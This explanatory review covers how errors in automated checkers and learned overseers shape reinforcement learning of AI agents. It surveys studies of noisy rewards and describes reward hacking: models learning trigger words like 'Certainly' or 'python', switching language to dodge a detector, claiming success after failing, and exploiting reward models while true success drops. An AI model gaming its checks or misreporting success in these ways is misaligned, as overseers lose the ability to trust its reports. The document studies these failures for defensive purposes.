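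Systematic errors make the second round less effective. In the earlier example, the checker passes 80% of failures that look finished and 2% of other failures. The first round still takes the agent to 80%, but the second takes it only to 83%, because by then nearly all the remaining failures look finished and the checker hardly distinguishes them from successes.

### The group-relative advantage

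Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection in small steps. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight.
2. The checker or overseer gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
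4. It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each pass has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to this signal. Let a and b again be the false-positive and false-negative rates, and let s be the agent's true success rate on a task. A true success earns 1 − b on average and a true failure earns a. The average reward is a + J × s, by the same calculation as for the score an overseer learns. Subtracting this average gives:

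true success: (1 − b) − (a + J × s) = J × (1 − s)

true failure: a − (a + J × s) = −J × s

With a perfect checker, the same quantities would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J. The false-positive rate doesn't appear as a separate term because it raises every attempt's expected reward equally.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a further effect because errors change the spread of the rewards. In groups of eight with the running example's error rates, the difference in average advantage between successes and failures falls to 74% of its error-free value on a task with a 40% success rate, close to the J of 0.75. It falls to 65% on a task with a 5% success rate.

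### Slower learning or a worse agent?

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that if J is positive, an agent eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect rewards, but more slowly. If J is 0, the agent drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They tested this by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the test results at random, trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

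| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Every run had the same budget and the noisy ones ended lower, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training catches up. Rad and colleagues leave the long-run result open.

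The paper's own theory also includes a case where noisy training never catches up. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from the starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J makes it settle at a lower accuracy.

Even when errors are random, J alone doesn't determine how much damage they do. In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did slightly more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards offers a better explanation. When successes are rare, many false positives spread the rewards out and weaken the signal. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the average signal in a group of eight is about a quarter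 stronger with only false negatives than with only false positives.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that an agent can tolerate a lot of noise in the test results used to train it. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three to six repeats of each main setting. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert the test results for the whole group of attempts. The average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of clean training with up to 20% of groups inverted, and was about 2 points lower at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

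Inverting whole groups is also an unusually mild kind of error. If all eight attempts fail, inverting the group makes all eight pass, and the advantages are still 0. If only one attempt is inverted, that failure becomes the only pass in its group and gets an advantage of 2.65. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting groups lowered the final score least. With 10% noise, the score was 0.883 when they inverted groups, 0.863 when they inverted individual attempts and 0.852 when they inverted individual tests, compared with 0.884 for clean training. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

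*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes an earlier study's finding that a model learned mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that study's data and found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model's accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training with a reward for putting the answer in the required format.

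They also tested human errors, using 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Of these, 372 had a wrong reference query. Training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on corrected versions, across five starting models.

The two studies are compatible because they test different errors. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at every encounter, so the errors averaged out. With a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every correct answer to that problem and accepts one particular wrong answer every time, so its J on that problem is negative even if its average over all problems is high. Zhu and Kang's wrong references also came from mistakes by the same kind of model as the one being trained, so that model was likely to give those answers and be rewarded.

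Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction. If the reference is a wrong answer that the model never gives, every attempt fails and every advantage is 0, so the wrong answer is not rewarded but the training is wasted. When they replaced references with strings that the model was very unlikely to produce, the model averaged 44.5 on six mathematics benchmarks with 10% of references replaced and 36.1 with half replaced.

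### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums of long decimal numbers, which a program can always compute correctly, and built specific faults into the checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
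| Random errors | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in the model's usual format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

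Systematic false positives were worse because the models learned to trigger them. With the checker that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, so the reward no longer distinguished exact answers from near misses, and learning stalled.

Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The two faults had different effects because the model behaved differently with each trigger word. It put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, but with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number.

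Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. If the trigger is common at the start and its answers are worse than average, rewarding it causes a collapse. If they are better than average, accuracy rises and then levels off. A rare trigger with bad answers tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it.

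In another test, they changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made strictly fewer errors, but models trained with it did worse, so a developer choosing by error rate would have picked the worse checker. The change probably pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

### Training on naturally leaky tests

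Egashira and colleagues designed their faults to be easy to exploit, whereas Zhang studied faults that already existed in a public test suite. Zhang trained two versions of each model on 250 short programming tasks, one rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained for 400 steps with five repeats of each version. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters.

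The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two versions of the main model performed almost equally on new tasks, with the one trained on the stronger tests 0.20 points better. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as important. The earlier audit found that about half of the programs that received the extra reward were wrong, so the similar performance can't be explained by the stronger tests misjudging correct programs.

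Wrong programs also did not become more common. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones made up about 15% of rewarded attempts both early in training and at the end, and doubling the length of training didn't increase the share. About 7% of rewarded attempts were truly wrong programs, and that share showed no clear increase either. Most of the recurring mistakes already appeared in programs written by the untrained models. Training on the weak tests didn't remove these mistakes, but it didn't teach the models new ones.

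Zhang's results may differ from Egashira and colleagues' because the fault in the latter's rewards applied more widely. One trigger word earned a reward on every sum, so a model could learn to use it every time. A weak test for one programming task accepts a mistake that often won't pass the tests for the next task. Larger models or longer training might still find a general way to exploit weak tests, and Zhang doesn't rule this out.

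Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies up to September 2026 and found the same pattern across the field. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

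The starting model can matter as much as the noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute such differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Llama models performed better with noisy rewards if they were first trained on written-out reasoning.

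### What carries over to learned overseers

The formula for J applies to any source of pass/fail rewards, including an overseer whose scores a developer converts to pass or fail with a cut-off. But a learned overseer's false positives probably resemble those caused by trigger words more than those caused by weak tests. An overseer that has learned to give higher scores for a confident closing message will do so on every task, so an agent can earn more reward across all tasks by learning to end with one.

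Using the overseer's raw scores as rewards can also amplify small, meaningless differences between attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and the overseer scores the four with a confident summary at 0.22 and the other four at 0.20. Standard GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1. By contrast, if a checker failed all eight, the agent would learn nothing from them. On tasks where every attempt is equally good or equally bad, the agent therefore learns only from score differences unrelated to correctness. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, so small score differences produce small advantages.

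Experiments outside agent tasks show that models can quickly exploit a learned judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

### Agents trained against learned reward models

Gupta and Joshi state that no training studies of verification for agents exist, but several earlier experiments provide direct evidence. The clearest comes from Choudhury, who trained a text-game agent using rewards from a process reward model that had been trained on 10,000 runs. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to drop from 82%, eventually falling to 70%, while the scores from the reward model kept rising.

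Choudhury tried to detect when an agent was exploiting its reward model, without measuring the agent's true success. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once the agent started to exploit one of them, but all the scores kept rising. This would happen if the models had learned the same systematic errors, because each part of the data contains the same misleading pattern.

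*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to reward an agent on a nut-assembly task. The model often signaled success too early, and the agent collected more and more of this reward without ever completing the task.

Training an agent against a learned reward model sometimes works. Xi and colleagues used their AgentPRM to train a 3-billion-parameter agent in a grid world and a crafting game, and the agent improved more steadily than with the other reward models they tried. In software engineering, SWE-RM raised an agent's success rate when combined with test results. The tests may have limited how far the agent shifted towards behaviour that SWE-RM overrated, but Shum and colleagues didn't check that explanation.

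Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen3 8B from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the scores the judge gave it rose. Each result comes from a single run. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted success.

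*ZeroGUI* (2025), which trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, likewise found that a judge's false positives did more damage than its false negatives. Its developers hid the agent's messages from the judge because the agent sometimes claimed success after failing. They also ran the judge several times and, in the strictest version, gave a reward only if every run returned "success".

### How error rates move during training

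An overseer's false-positive rate depends on which failures it is given, so the rate can change even when the overseer doesn't. In the running example, one failure in six looks finished, and the rate is 15%. If half of the failures looked finished, the same overseer's rate would be 41%. Training tends to raise the rate because it reinforces whatever the overseer passes.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. At the start, 40% of the agent's runs succeed, 10% fail but look finished, and 50% fail without looking finished. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of run by e raised to the power of its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The table compares two overseers that both pass 90% of successes. One passes 80% of the failures that look finished, and the other passes 95%.

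| Round | True success (80% overseer) | True success (95% overseer) | Runs passed (95% overseer) | J (95% overseer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 47% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 86% | 75% | 90% | −0.01 |
| 20 | 97% | 60% | 92% | −0.05 |
| 50 | Over 99% | 25% | 94% | −0.05 |
| 100 | Over 99% | 3% | 95% | −0.05 |

The two overseers are almost identical at the start, with a J of 0.75 and 0.73. The first eventually trains a nearly perfect agent, while the second improves the agent for about five rounds and then ruins it, even though the overseer's pass rate rises throughout. Choudhury's agent followed the same course, at least until he stopped training.

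This also reconciles Rad and colleagues' theory with the collapses. The sign of J determines whether the agent is improving or getting worse at any moment, but J depends on the agent's current runs, and training can push it below zero. Rad and colleagues mention that error rates may drift but kept them fixed in their experiments. The second overseer would have scored well in an audit before training, so the audit would not have revealed this risk.

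Corrections based on measured error rates have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) adjusts an evaluator's rewards using the evaluator's false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on a separate sample. It warns that these rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens. In the model above, a correction that still assumed the original false-positive rate of 17.5% would rescale the rewards, but the same runs would score highest. The agent would therefore still move towards the convincing failures.

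New trusted labels can prevent some of this damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. When they used the correct checker in one step out of ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it in every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

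A developer can also retrain the overseer on the agent's latest runs, as Choudhury does between rounds of training. This helps only if the new labels are better than the overseer's own verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on the phrases that had fooled it. Its false positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found other phrases that it still accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. A developer therefore has to keep auditing fresh runs throughout training and track the true success rate in those audits rather than the overseer's score.
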